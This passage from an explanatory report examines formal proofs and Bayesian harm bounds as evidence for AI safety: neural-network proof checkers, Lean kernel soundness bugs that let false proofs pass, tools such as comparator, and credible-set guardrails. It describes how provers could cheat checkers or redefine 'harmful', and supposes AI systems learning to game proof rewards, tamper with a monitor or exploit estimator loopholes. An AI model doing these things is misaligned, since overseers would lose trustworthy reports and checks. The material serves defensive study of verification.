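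A year later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, used Imandra to prove that the core of a new version is correct. If this checker accepts the Farkas vector at a leaf, the linear constraints there have no solution. They also proved that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every possibility and that all eight of Marabou's ReLU rules are valid. They did not combine these results into a proof that a network has no counterexample whenever the checker accepts the whole tree, and left that for future work. The best SAT checkers already have such a theorem.

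Both versions were much slower than the C++ checker.

| Proofs checked | C++, floating-point | Imandra, exact |
|---|---|---|
| Five ACAS Xu proofs (2023) | 3 to 15 seconds each | 5 to 37 minutes each |
| 90 robot-navigation proofs (2024) | 0.05 seconds on average | 106 seconds on average |

The slowdown was about 150-fold on the ACAS Xu proofs and about 2,000-fold on the robot-navigation proofs. For the robot-navigation queries, exact checking took more than 100 times as long as Marabou had needed to solve them and write the proofs. Desmartin and colleagues believe that much of the slowdown comes from data structures they chose because it was easier to prove theorems about them, so a faster checker that still uses exact arithmetic may be possible.

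The 2023 version also had a quick mode that accepted all lemmas without checking them. With a different data structure, it took 11 to 50 seconds per ACAS Xu proof. This mode is little use to an outsider, because lemmas made up most of each proof and a single false one could rule out a real counterexample.

Even an exact checker leaves one rounding problem unsolved. The proof is about a network that calculates with exact numbers, but the network people run rounds its results on a chip. An input close to the limit could therefore satisfy the property in the proof but violate it in use. George and colleagues address this with a bit-accurate model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic inside the proof assistant Lean. Proofs can then refer to the rounded values, although someone still has to establish that the chip behaves like the model. Calculating with the model is also much slower. One stage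 in refining a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

### Removing lemmas that the proof doesn't need

Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear which ones the proof will need. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that they could delete most of these lemmas in nearly all of their tests. Their method starts from the Farkas vector at a finished leaf, identifies the lemmas the sum relies on and the earlier lemmas those rely on, and deletes the rest.

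A further step removes lemmas that the sum uses but doesn't need. Suppose the query in the small example were y ≥ 2.5. In the case x ≥ 0, the lemma ReLU(−x) = 0 leads to 0 ≤ −1.5. Without the lemma, the only available bound is ReLU(−x) ≤ 1, and the sum becomes 0 ≤ −0.5. This is still a contradiction, so the lemma is unnecessary. For the original query, y ≥ 1.5, removing the lemma would give 0 ≤ 0.5, which is not a contradiction, so the lemma is needed.

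The table shows averages per query for four of the six sets of tests, before and after minimisation. Proof size is the number of Farkas vectors, including those for lemmas.

| Networks | Proof size | Solving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 s | 66 → 8 s |
| Digit recognition (CORA) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 s | 1,633 → 365 s |
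| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 s | 14 → 3 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 s | 0.32 → 0.11 s |

For the digit-recognition network, checking the original proofs took longer than solving the queries. After minimisation it took about a quarter as long. These times are for Marabou's own checker, not the one in Imandra. If exact checking were again 150 times slower, the 365 seconds would become about 15 hours per query.

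Smaller proofs also helped Marabou finish more queries. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the earlier version ran out on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 unsatisfiable. When Marabou deleted unused lemmas as it ran, it never ran out of memory and proved 107 unsatisfiable, though another 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit.

### Proofs from bound propagation

Other verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, work mainly by bound propagation. They start from the range of the inputs and calculate limits for each layer in turn, through to the output. The simplest version uses only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. In the small example, this gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to rule out 1.5.

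CROWN methods get tighter limits by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, with equality at both ends of the range, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which rules out y ≥ 1.5 without any splitting. A certificate can list the lines and the resulting limits, and a checker can recalculate them.

George and colleagues built a checker in Lean for certificates from α,β-CROWN. The certificate gives the range of each unit, the lines that bound it, and any assumptions about which units are active. The checker recalculates the limits for each unit and accepts the certificate only if they match. In a simpler test, they certified a digit classifier with a single linear layer and no ReLU units. The checker confirmed for 318 of 360 test images that no change of up to 0.02 in any input could alter a correct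 answer, and it took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per image.

Networks with ReLU units were harder. George and colleagues compared several methods on 30 queries about a network that recognises handwritten digits.

| Method | Queries proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ranges, checked in Lean | 0 of 30 | 6 seconds |
| CROWN lines, checked in Lean | 6 of 30 | 14 to 23 seconds |
| α-CROWN, unchecked | 13 of 30 | 8 seconds |

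The checked methods proved fewer than half as many queries as the unchecked one. The six successes also provide less assurance than a Lean theorem normally does, because the program used ordinary floating-point numbers for speed. Lean's kernel cannot check floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could have affected the results.

Exact fractions would avoid that problem. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that a verifier write a certificate in fractions for every step of bound propagation, so that a checker can confirm each one without rounding. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* describes how to combine the certificates from two branches of a split into a single lemma that holds before the split. An outsider who wants a limit on the probability of harm would need a probabilistic guarantee.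 Newer verifiers can give such guarantees about networks, but they still lack proof certificates, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*.

### The distance to a language model

The digit-recognition network in Isac and colleagues' tests had seven layers of 250 ReLU units and, with 28-by-28-pixel images as input, about 575,000 adjustable parameters. Each ACAS Xu network had only 300 units. The tests covered every set of problems from the field's annual competition on which the proof-writing version of Marabou "reasonably scales", so they roughly show what that program could handle in 2025. Other tools may handle more.

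OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 300,000 times as many as the digit-recognition network. Developers of leading models now rarely publish parameter counts. Faster computers alone are unlikely to make verification practical for networks this large, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete even for networks that use only ReLU, so some safe networks probably have no short certificate, as with unsatisfiable formulas in SAT.

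Language models also contain operations that can't be split into linear pieces, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. Isac and colleagues' method doesn't cover these operations because it handles only functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU. George and colleagues have defined softmax and the other parts of a language model's attention mechanism in Lean. These definitions make it possible to state a theorem about a language model, but someone still has to prove it.

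The properties in these tests are also simple limits on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Nobody knows how to express "this answer will not help anyone make a pathogen" in that form. Marabou is far from being able to produce proofs for a guardrail as capable as the AI system it guards.

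## What does a checked proof leave on trust?

An outsider who relies on a checked proof has to trust the checker's logic and code, the compiler that builds it, the hardware that runs it, the formal statement, and the specification and world model behind that statement. The checker is the easiest of these to double-check, but checkers had serious faults in the summer of 2026.

### Bugs in the kernel

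A soundness bug is a fault that makes a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can be enough to prove anything, because any statement follows from a contradiction. A builder who could get a kernel to accept a proof that 0 = 1 could also get it to accept a proof that an AI system never causes harm.

Many proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs, as the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out. The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) keep a public list of its critical bugs.

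On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean had accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians have failed to settle it for nearly a century. The disproof, which Kumar produced with the help of AI, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

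The bug affected certain data types that users define in terms of other types. The kernel checks such a definition by building a simpler version, but that version left out any parameter that no part of the definition used. The kernel therefore never checked what the user had supplied for that parameter, and the false proof supplied an invalid expression for it. Lean's developers say they had a fix ready an hour after they received a bug report, in an account that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

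Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, does check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. But a version from the week before had an unrelated bug, and the false proof used an expression that this version wrongly accepted, so it passed both checkers. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of Lean's design.

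Two separately written kernels will rarely fail on the same step by accident. A capable prover that searches for weaknesses can still combine a bug in one with a different bug in the other. Running both kernels makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, but an outsider has to keep both up to date and make sure that neither derives from the other.

Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list five soundness bugs, including the one behind the Collatz proof. Two could affect even users of comparator, Lean's tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, unless they also ran a checker such as nanoda. According to Lean's notice of 22 July, Patrick Hulin had found one of the less serious bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On 21 August, Lean's developers released a further patch that made the kernel reject another kind of malformed definition.

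Anyone can now submit a kernel to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site. Lean's developers (2026) explain that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. In Lean's published results, lean4lean rejects all 97 invalid test proofs but also 7 of 150 valid ones. Rejecting a valid proof is a nuisance, but it cannot make anyone believe a false theorem. Kiota, a newer kernel written from scratch, rejects 95 of the invalid proofs and gives no verdict on the other two, according to Lean's page on the checker. Either kernel can check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 40 minutes, so running a second kernel takes little time.

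Mario Carneiro and others are trying to prove that lean4lean is correct. They have not yet covered nested data types, the kind that the false Collatz proof exploited. Even a complete proof would have to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who doubts Lean's logic could ask for a proof in a system with different foundations, such as Isabelle, though that might mean redoing much of the work.

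### Code that runs outside the kernel

Some Lean proofs require trust in the compiler as well as the kernel. To prove that a large number is prime, for example, a user can have Lean compile a primality test, run it as machine code and add the result as an axiom. This can be much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the kernel doesn't check the result.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display its usual check marks beside a very short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up text, not in the kernel, and was present in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

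Lean's reference manual describes how to detect such proofs. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and an outsider can reject any proof that uses axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The kernel then has to do all the calculations itself. Since August 2026, it has been able to do this for floating-point arithmetic, which matters for neural networks, because Lean's floating-point numbers now have a logical definition. For example, the kernel can confirm that 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3 in that arithmetic. This could remove one source of the numerical errors that affect neural network verifiers.

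A Lean file can also run arbitrary programs while Lean is processing it. A malicious file could alter the checker, or the theorem the outsider sees on screen, before the check begins. Comparator guards against this by processing the file in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, then exporting the proof as plain data and checking it outside the sandbox. The outsider still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware.

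Hardware can fail in ways that no proof about software covers. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. Because a certificate is a file, sceptics can check it on several computers from different manufacturers, so an error in one chip is unlikely to affect every check.

If the proof is about a program, the software that runs the program must be trustworthy too. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a bug hunt in lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The hunt found two faults, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One was a memory error in the C++ software that runs Lean programs. The other let an attacker make the program stop responding, which the specification did not rule out.

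### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A correct proof can establish a theorem that nobody wanted. Suppose a laboratory wants to know that a process never makes more of a toxin than a legal limit allows. It defines the safety margin as the limit minus the amount produced, and asks for a proof that the margin is never negative. In Lean, the builder could write:

```
theorem margin (limit amount : Nat) :
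    limit - amount ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the amount of toxin is within the limit. `Nat` is Lean's type for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and subtraction in this type stops at 0. If the limit is 5 grams and the process makes 8, the margin should be −3, but Lean calculates it as 0. The theorem is therefore true for any amount of toxin. Stating it as `amount ≤ limit` would have avoided the problem.

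Contradictory assumptions also make a theorem empty, because anything follows from them. Jason Rute (2025) warned in the Lean community's online chat that a proof may look convincing because of something as simple as inconsistent variables placed before the theorem. An outsider can test for this by asking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once.

Comparator checks whether the builder has proved the statement that both sides agreed on. The outsider writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. The builder submits a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator exports both files and confirms that the statement and every definition it uses are identical in both. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and sends the proof to the kernel and, if the outsider wishes, to nanoda.

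Comparing the definitions is essential because a builder could leave the wording of a theorem such as "no approved sequence is harmful" unchanged and redefine "harmful" so that nothing qualifies. Comparator would reject that submission. SafeVerify, a similar tool listed in Reservoir, Lean's package index, compares the compiled versions of the two files. Comparator's developers avoid loading compiled files because an attacker could tamper with them.

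An outsider can also leave a definition for the builder to fill in, but Lean's *Comparator* documentation warns that this is easy to abuse. In its example, the solver is supposed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, by filling in "true" or "false" and proving that this is equivalent to the hypothesis. A cheat can fill in the hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. A request for "some upper bound on the probability of harm" has the same weakness, because a builder could supply 1, so the outsider should fix the limit in advance.

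No tool can check whether the agreed statement expresses what people meant. Lecture notes from MIT call the risk that it doesn't "specification risk" and leave it to humans. For a safety claim, outsiders could write the statement themselves and test it on known cases. If a definition of "dangerous pathogen" doesn't include smallpox, they should reject it before anyone starts a proof.

Recent mathematics shows how much outsiders can check once they agree on a statement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems by Astra, a then-unreleased model. According to Quartz (2026), the company published a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs with no "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. The absence of "sorry" doesn't guarantee that a result is true, since the false Collatz disproof had none either. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*,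 OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, but anyone with a computer can also check them.

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by another unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. An outsider can check these proofs without access to the model or knowledge of how it works, but does need to read the formal statements and definitions, though not the arguments. OpenAI has said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Readers depend on expert reviewers for those results, as they did for OpenAI's submissions in February. *Our First Proof submissions* said that correctness was hard to establish without such reviewers.

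*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. The flaw can come from a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max expects AI systems to learn to cheat if their training rewards them for proofs that Lean accepts.

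Thomas, who writes and reviews software for inspecting and modifying Lean code, thinks people will notice sooner. An exploit that gets past the kernel tends to look wrong when checked in another way. For example, if someone writes the invalid definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. This is a good reason to expect experts to find kernel exploits quickly. It is a weaker reason to expect them to catch wrong statements, which can appear normal in every program that inspects them, and Thomas admits to having said little about those.

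### When the model is wrong

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs will not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, mainly because nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used the tool PropCheck to show that bugs in the lander's code would not make its software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

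Biology is much harder to model than a lander's software. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's initial state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds notes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

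A reader commenting on Dickson's essay calls this a straw man. The proposals include narrower claims, such as that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that requires a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but does not need a simulated patient. This answers the objection only for the narrow claim, because no list includes pathogens that nobody has designed yet.

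Dickson also reads the advocates as promising a failure rate of 0%. The framework that Dalrymple, Nora Ammann and their co-authors proposed also allows upper bounds on probability and models that leave some behaviour unspecified. Suppose a proof shows that a sealed laboratory has at most a 0.1% chance of releasing a virus, and nobody knows how dangerous the virus is. Even if the model allows any outcome after a release, the probability of harm from a release is still at most 0.1%, so the proof doesn't need a simulation of the human body. But if the laboratory plans to give the virus to patients, the same model yields a useless bound of 100%. Crude models can therefore support strong proofs about containment, but claims about what happens after contact with people need the biology that Dickson says is missing.

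Most of this criticism applies just as much to a learned probability estimate, which can be badly wrong if every available theory leaves out the real danger. Missing measurements make a Bayesian estimate less certain and force a proof to cover a wider range of possibilities.

Having to write everything down formally is a problem mainly for proofs. Dickson doubts that anyone can define misinformation precisely, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. A learned estimator does not need a formal definition, but outsiders cannot inspect the definition it uses instead.

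Dickson expects AI to help with proving theorems, but much less with modelling, where experts have already spent millions of hours. He thinks AI will give major help with the missing models only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Supporters of formal methods reply that the past is a poor guide, because AI systems will become much better at mathematics and will also make attackers far more dangerous. The OpenAI manuscripts support the supporters' optimism about proofs, but they are not evidence that AI can model a virus or a society, because a mathematical theorem needs no measurements of the world.

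The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director, to work on modelling as well as proof. The original plan included a common language in which specialists could write world models and specifications, along with software for checking certificates against them. Specialists using these tools would still have to get the science in their models right.

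Dickson's last objection would apply even if the model were perfect. An outsider with a proof about a DNA synthesiser must establish that the machine on the bench is the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. Users of an online chatbot cannot even see the machine. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive, continuous inspections, and he doubts that leading AI companies would agree to them. The same difficulty affects every kind of evidence about a particular system. For instance, a guardrail's excellent calibration record does not help users if the builder has since replaced the network.

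## How does a posterior-based harm bound work?

A proof about harm relies on a world model that somebody has chosen. A posterior-based harm bound is an upper limit on the probability of harm that considers many theories and uses data to decide which of them to take seriously. Bengio, Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and four co-authors prove several such bounds in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

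A posterior-based harm bound is meant to limit the probability of harm according to the true theory, the one that generates the data, without knowing which theory that is. The problem is like that of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, and one of whom is right. If the committee votes, the others may outvote the member who is right. If it always goes by the member who predicts the most harm, it cannot underestimate the danger. But nearly every action is catastrophic under some possible theory, so a useful bound has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one.

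### Independent observations

In the simplest case, the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. Suppose the theories form a finite or infinite list, no two make identical predictions, and the true theory has a prior above zero. The true theory's posterior then approaches 1 as observations accumulate, by a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. From some point on, it is therefore higher than the posterior of any other theory.

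Proposition 3.3 turns this into a bound. Write w for a theory's posterior and h for the probability of harm it gives for the proposed action. Let c, the cautious theory, be the one with the largest product w × h. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

w(true) × h(c) ≥ w(c) × h(c) ≥ w(true) × h(true).

Dividing by w(true) gives h(c) ≥ h(true), so the probability of harm that the cautious theory predicts is an upper limit on the true probability.

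Nobody can tell from the data whether the true theory has overtaken its rivals in posterior probability, and therefore whether the bound applies yet. A rival that makes almost the same predictions as the true theory may take a very long time to fall behind.

The true theory must have a prior above zero. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior weight are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head favours the 60% theory, and each tail favours the 40% theory by the same factor. The posterior of the 60% theory therefore keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, however long the tossing goes on.

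### When the data depend on earlier actions

An AI system that acts doesn't get independent data, because its actions affect what it observes and it changes its actions as it learns. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by this posterior. If the posterior falls from 0.5 to 0.05, W rises from 2 to 20.

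For example, suppose the true theory and one rival each have a posterior of 0.5 before a laboratory test. A positive result has a probability of 0.5 under the true theory and 0.9 under the rival.

| Result | Probability under the true theory | New posterior of the true theory | New W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45) = 0.357 | 2.8 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.833 | 1.2 |

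The average of the new values is 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2, which is what W was before the test.

This is no accident. Let q(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and let p(z) be the average probability that all the theories give to it, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the true theory by q(z)/p(z), so it multiplies W by p(z)/q(z). Since z really does occur with probability q(z), the average new value of W is

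Σ q(z) × W × p(z)/q(z) = W × Σ p(z) ≤ W.

The sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true theory, so the values of p(z) add up to at most 1. W therefore doesn't rise on average, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is a supermartingale.

Under Ville's inequality, from 1939, a supermartingale that is never negative has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes it as the sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality, which limits a single random quantity in the same way. Bengio and his co-authors explain it with a share whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 10% chance of multiplying by ten, you could buy the share, wait for that to happen and make a profit on average, which is impossible.

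W starts at 1 divided by the prior of the true theory. Setting k to 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.5, the posterior has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below 0.05.

The word "ever" matters because a guardrail judges one action after another as data come in. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) warn in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* that repeatedly recalculating ordinary statistics on growing data can quickly lead to overconfidence. Proposition 4.2 covers the whole sequence at once, so repeated use does not weaken it.

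No general result can do much better. Suppose the true theory has a small prior and gives the first observation a 10% chance of being 1, while a rival theory gives it a 100% chance. The two theories make the same predictions about all later observations. In one case out of ten, the first observation is 1 and the posterior of the true theory drops to about a tenth of its prior, and no later data can raise it again.

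### The credible set

The guardrail can now ignore theories with very low posteriors, with only a limited risk of ignoring the true one. It ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories above it. The theories it keeps form the credible set, I^α. A smaller α lets in more theories. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) used the same kind of set for an AI system that learns to imitate a person.

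By Proposition 4.4, if α < δ × P(true theory), where P is the prior, then the true theory is in the credible set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. With at least that probability, the posterior of the true theory stays at or above δ × P(true theory) (Proposition 4.2), and therefore above α. A theory with a posterior above α is always in the credible set because the running total is never more than 1.

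Proposition 4.5 is the harm bound itself. Under the same condition, and with the same probability of at least 1 − δ,

h(true) ≤ the largest h of any theory in I^α

at every step and for every action the system might propose.

Keeping several theories helps when the data cannot distinguish between them. Suppose one theory predicts when a laboratory accident occurs and another predicts when the monitoring system records one. As long as the monitor works, both predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change. With a small enough α, both are very likely to stay in the credible set. If tampering with the monitor is harm under the correct theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. It might not block later attempts, because once the monitor has failed, its records support the wrong theory.

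### Three theories about a DNA sequence

Suppose there are three theories about a proposed DNA sequence: that its product is inert, mildly toxic or highly toxic. Their priors add up to 0.95. The other 0.05 is for theories that nobody has listed, and the calculation sets it aside. With α = 0.05 and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Inert | Mildly toxic | Highly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
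| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood of the data | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Weight (prior × likelihood) | 0.005 | 0.0012 | 0.00015 |
| Running total | 0.005 | 0.0062 | 0.00635 |
| Weight ÷ running total | 1 | 0.19 | 0.024 |
| In the credible set? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

The weights don't need rescaling into posteriors, because the scaling factor would cancel in the division. The credible set contains the inert and mildly toxic theories, so the bound is the larger of their two predictions, 0.02.

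How far the 2% can be trusted depends on which theory is true. The theorem requires δ to be greater than α divided by the prior of the true theory, so δ must exceed 0.10 if the product is inert, 0.17 if it is mildly toxic and 0.33 if it is highly toxic. If it is highly toxic, the theorem guarantees only that the bound holds with a probability of about 67%, and it fails for these data because the true probability of harm would be 30% and the guardrail would give 2%.

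The theorem therefore guarantees only that, before the data come in, the probability that a given action will pass a 2% guardrail and cause harm is at most 2% plus δ. That limit is about 19% if the mildly toxic theory is true. The builder counts δ only once for the whole sequence of actions, but has to count the 2% again for each action.

Other rules give very different answers from the same table.

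| Rule | Estimate or bound |
|---|---|
| Average over the theories, weighted by posterior | 1.2% |
| Proposition 4.5, worst theory in the credible set | 2% |
| Proposition 4.3, a weaker bound without a credible set | about 14% |
| Proposition 3.3, theory with the largest w × h | 30% |

Proposition 4.3 divides the largest product w × h by δ × P(true theory). Here that divisor is just over 0.05. If it were 0.005, the bound would be more than 100%, too high to be useful. Proposition 3.3 picks the highly toxic theory because its predicted harm is large enough to make up for its low posterior. With a 5% limit, the average and the credible set would let the laboratory make the sequence, but the other two rules would not.

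Lowering α to 0.02 would bring the highly toxic theory into the credible set and raise the bound to 30%. The smallest possible δ would fall to about 0.04, 0.07 or 0.13, depending on which theory is true. The builder would get a more reliable guarantee, but of a much weaker claim.

### Why the size of the prior matters

Realistic theories would have far smaller priors than the ones in the table. If each extra bit halves the prior, as in Scientist AI, a theory 100 bits longer than the shortest one has a prior below 10⁻³⁰. A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of text, and a true theory of human biology would be much longer than that. Even with just 100 extra bits, a δ of 1% would require α below about 10⁻³². The credible set could then include very far-fetched theories, and one of them might predict disaster from almost any action.

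Cohen and colleagues suggest collecting observations first and then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. The true theory's weight can grow exponentially if many other theories disagree with it about those observations. In one of their simulations, an AI system with α = 10⁻¹⁴ learned to imitate a travel agent, starting with about half a million models of how she chose restaurants for three fussy clients. When the leading models disagreed, it could ask her to choose. Over 20 runs, it asked about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. A tiny α was practical because the data quickly separated the models and being cautious only meant asking a question.

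Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe a set of theories that doesn't require knowing the size of the true theory's prior, as long as that prior is above zero. The set keeps each theory whose posterior is more than δ times its prior. In the DNA example, the highly toxic theory drops out once δ reaches 0.15. The bound is then 2%, and it holds with probability at least 85% whichever of the three theories is true.

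A set that keeps every theory whose posterior is high relative to its prior stops being useful when the list of theories is long. Consider a theory that agrees with the best one about all the data so far but predicts that the next action will start an epidemic. Because it fits the data so well, its posterior is high relative to its prior, and the set keeps it no matter how small that prior is. If the list includes such a theory for every action, the bound is always 100%. The credible set I^α can exclude the epidemic theory because the theory's posterior is tiny in absolute terms. This depends on the prior, so somebody has to decide in advance that such theories deserve little weight.

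### The exploding bandit

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* also reports a simulation with a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. The simulation had ten arms, each with ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list specified which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of listed features it had, and individual rewards varied randomly around that average. There were only 1,024 possible lists, few enough to calculate the exact posterior probability of each.

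If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, which were also the most dangerous. The researchers tested four guardrails, each of which estimated the probability that an arm would cause an explosion and rejected the arm if that estimate exceeded a limit. An episode also ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

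| Guardrail | Estimate it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true probability | Almost no explosions with a low enough limit, many with a limit of 10% |
| Posterior average | Average over all theories | No explosions with low limits, frequent ones with higher limits |
| Proposition 3.3 | Theory with the largest w × h | Very cautious |
| Proposition 4.5 | Worst theory in the credible set | Small α: few explosions and little reward. α near 1: frequent explosions |

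A 10% limit was not safe even with perfect knowledge of each arm's danger. If an agent takes 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

With middling values of α, the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the simple average. Proposition 3.3 doesn't strictly apply to this bandit, because the data were not independent and two lists could predict identical rewards. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was still about as cautious as the one based on Proposition 4.5 with a small α.

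Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so for any α above about 0.001, the theorem behind Proposition 4.5 guarantees nothing, because its lower limit on the probability that the bound holds is below zero. The researchers tested how often the bound held in 10,000 episodes with randomly chosen arms and no explosions. For the larger values of α, it held much more often than the theorem guarantees.

That success came mostly from arms that were not very dangerous. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms with a true 50% chance of exploding. So even a guardrail that uses the exact posterior and is right about most actions can misjudge most of the ones it is meant to stop.

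### What an outsider can check

When there are only a few theories and all of them are listed, an outsider who has the priors, likelihoods and predictions of harm can recompute the DNA table in a few minutes. The proofs of the theorems are also short and public.

It is much harder to check whether the true theory is on the list. Bengio assumes a "sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, but no calculation on the listed theories can show that the prior is broad enough. A broader prior also tends to give each theory less weight, so α has to be smaller. Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are that the list must include the truth and that α must be chosen well. Choosing α well means estimating the prior of the unknown true theory, and they say they have no general guidance on how to do that. An outsider can see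 the prior of every theory on the list but can't tell which one to use in the theorem.

The theorems also take the predictions of harm as given, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* leaves finding a source of data about harm, from which a system could learn to make them, to future work. In a forum post introducing the paper, a co-author agrees that obtaining a reliable Bayesian reasoner is the hard part and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", rather than a formal proof of safety.

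A full theory of the world would be too large for these calculations, so the researchers hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations. They also expect to use amortized inference, which trains one network to answer all inference queries quickly instead of solving each one afresh. They warn that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. In the DNA example, a network that missed the mildly toxic theory would give a bound of 0.1% instead of 2%.

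The theorems do not cover such mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem, along with the risk that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit loopholes in the estimator. The more conservative threshold they propose helps only if the added margin is larger than the error.

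## How far can a trained network be from the exact posterior?

The theorems about credible sets assume exact posteriors, but for any realistic list of theories, a trained network would have to approximate them. There is no general limit on such a network's error on a single query. Its average error may be tiny while its error on a dangerous query is large, and its builder may be unable to tell from the training loss.

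### Four sources of error

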